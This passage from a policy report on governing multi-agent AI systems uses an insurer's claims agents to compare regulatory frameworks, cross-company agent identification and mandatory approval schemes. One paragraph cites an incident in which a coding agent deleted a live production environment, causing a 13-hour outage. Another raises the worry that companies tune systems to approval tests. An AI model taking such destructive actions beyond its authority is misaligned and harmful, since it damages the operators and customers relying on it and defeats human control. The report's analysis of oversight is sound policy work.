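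| World Economic Forum | Nobody | One profile for the whole system | Named owners | Incident log and regular renewal | Two gates with signatures |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific rules for agents | Competent human supervisors | Automatic logs and power to stop | Usually self-assessment |
| DORA | Most EU financial firms | No specific rules for agents | Management is responsible | Detection and reporting of incidents | Firm tests and approves changes |
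| NIST | Nobody | Work on agents under way | Clear responsibilities | Continuing risk management | Go/no-go decision |
| White House accord | Nobody; companies made voluntary commitments | Not specified | Internal safety teams | Outside auditors | Not specified |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that agree to it by contract | Tests of tool use | Named people answer for the agent | Logs and repeated tests | Testing before deployment |

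### When the agents belong to several organisations

All these instruments work best when one organisation controls the whole system. Once the assessment agent deals with a repair shop's agent, the insurer can change only its own side. Reid and colleagues set out who could act on each risk at each governance tier and where nobody currently can, but they make no policy recommendations.

If the shop belongs to the insurer's repair network, the contract between the two companies could define "authorised", require both to keep logs, provide for joint tests and name a person at each company who can stop its agent. If both use the same platform, its operator can impose such rules on every member. Joint tests may still be difficult because companies want to keep how their agents work secret. The World Economic Forum describes a buyer's agent and a seller's agent with different spending limits and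 approval rules, but offers no general method for resolving a conflict between them.

If the customer chose the shop, the insurer and the shop may have no contract or common platform. An insurance supervisor can inspect the insurer but usually has no authority over an independent repair shop. InfoCom notes that EU disclosure rules don't cover systems that communicate only with other machines. The shop's agent therefore has no duty under these rules to identify itself to the insurer's agent.

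Governments and standards bodies could help companies identify agents. The World Economic Forum suggests an "agent passport", a credential that lets other systems check whose agent they are dealing with and what it may do. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and certification. Either would help the insurer recognise the sixth agent in its system, but would not stop the shop's agent from misunderstanding "authorised" and ordering parts. The companies would still need agreed terms and a person who can correct the mistake.

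### Should governments require approval?

Under a mandatory scheme, an authority or a licensed assessor would have to approve the claims system before its release. One advantage is that insurers' results could be compared. If one insurer's monitor catches 85% of planted errors and a rival's catches 70%, the first insurer may just have planted easier errors. An assessor who gave both systems the same hidden set of claims could tell which monitor was better.

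Outside scrutiny is the other main advantage. Even an insurer with good engineers saves money by releasing the system early, while customers bear much of the cost of wrongful refusals and can't see the test results. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. An assessor might have asked why the agent could do that, though an approval would have prevented the outage only if the assessor had thought to test that action.

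The staff time needed for assessments depends heavily on how often systems change. The EU's evaluation unit for AI models has 36 staff, according to Stan. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, they would have 57,600 hours in total, enough to assess 960 versions of multi-agent systems at 60 hours per version. That would cover only about 37 systems if each changed every two weeks. This is only an illustration, since the unit has a different job. Licensed private assessors could do more of the work, but companies would then be paying the people who assess them.

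Delay can also harm the customers approval is meant to protect. If version 2 makes three wrong decisions a day and an authority takes 30 days to approve a correction, the error could affect 90 more claims. The law would therefore need a fast route for corrections, or a duty to stop using the faulty function while the authority decides.

The hardest objection to mandatory approval is that the tests are weak. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". Official approval based on weak tests could give customers false confidence and encourage companies to tune their systems to those tests. But the insurer's own tests have the same weaknesses, and it still has to decide. When the evidence is poor, mandatory approval keeps a system out of use until somebody shows that it is safe enough,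 whereas voluntary practice lets it run until somebody shows that it does harm.

That default is easiest to justify where mistakes are severe and hard to undo, as when agents decide on urgent medical treatment. For most other systems, the present evidence supports a more limited law that would require companies to keep an architecture record and test results, report serious incidents, and let outside inspectors rerun the tests. Inspectors would then collect the comparable data needed for a good approval test. Version 2, which handles 600 claims a day and has an employee check every bank account change, could reasonably be regulated this way. An inspector could start by testing it on 1,000 claims that the insurer has never seen, including some from a major storm.
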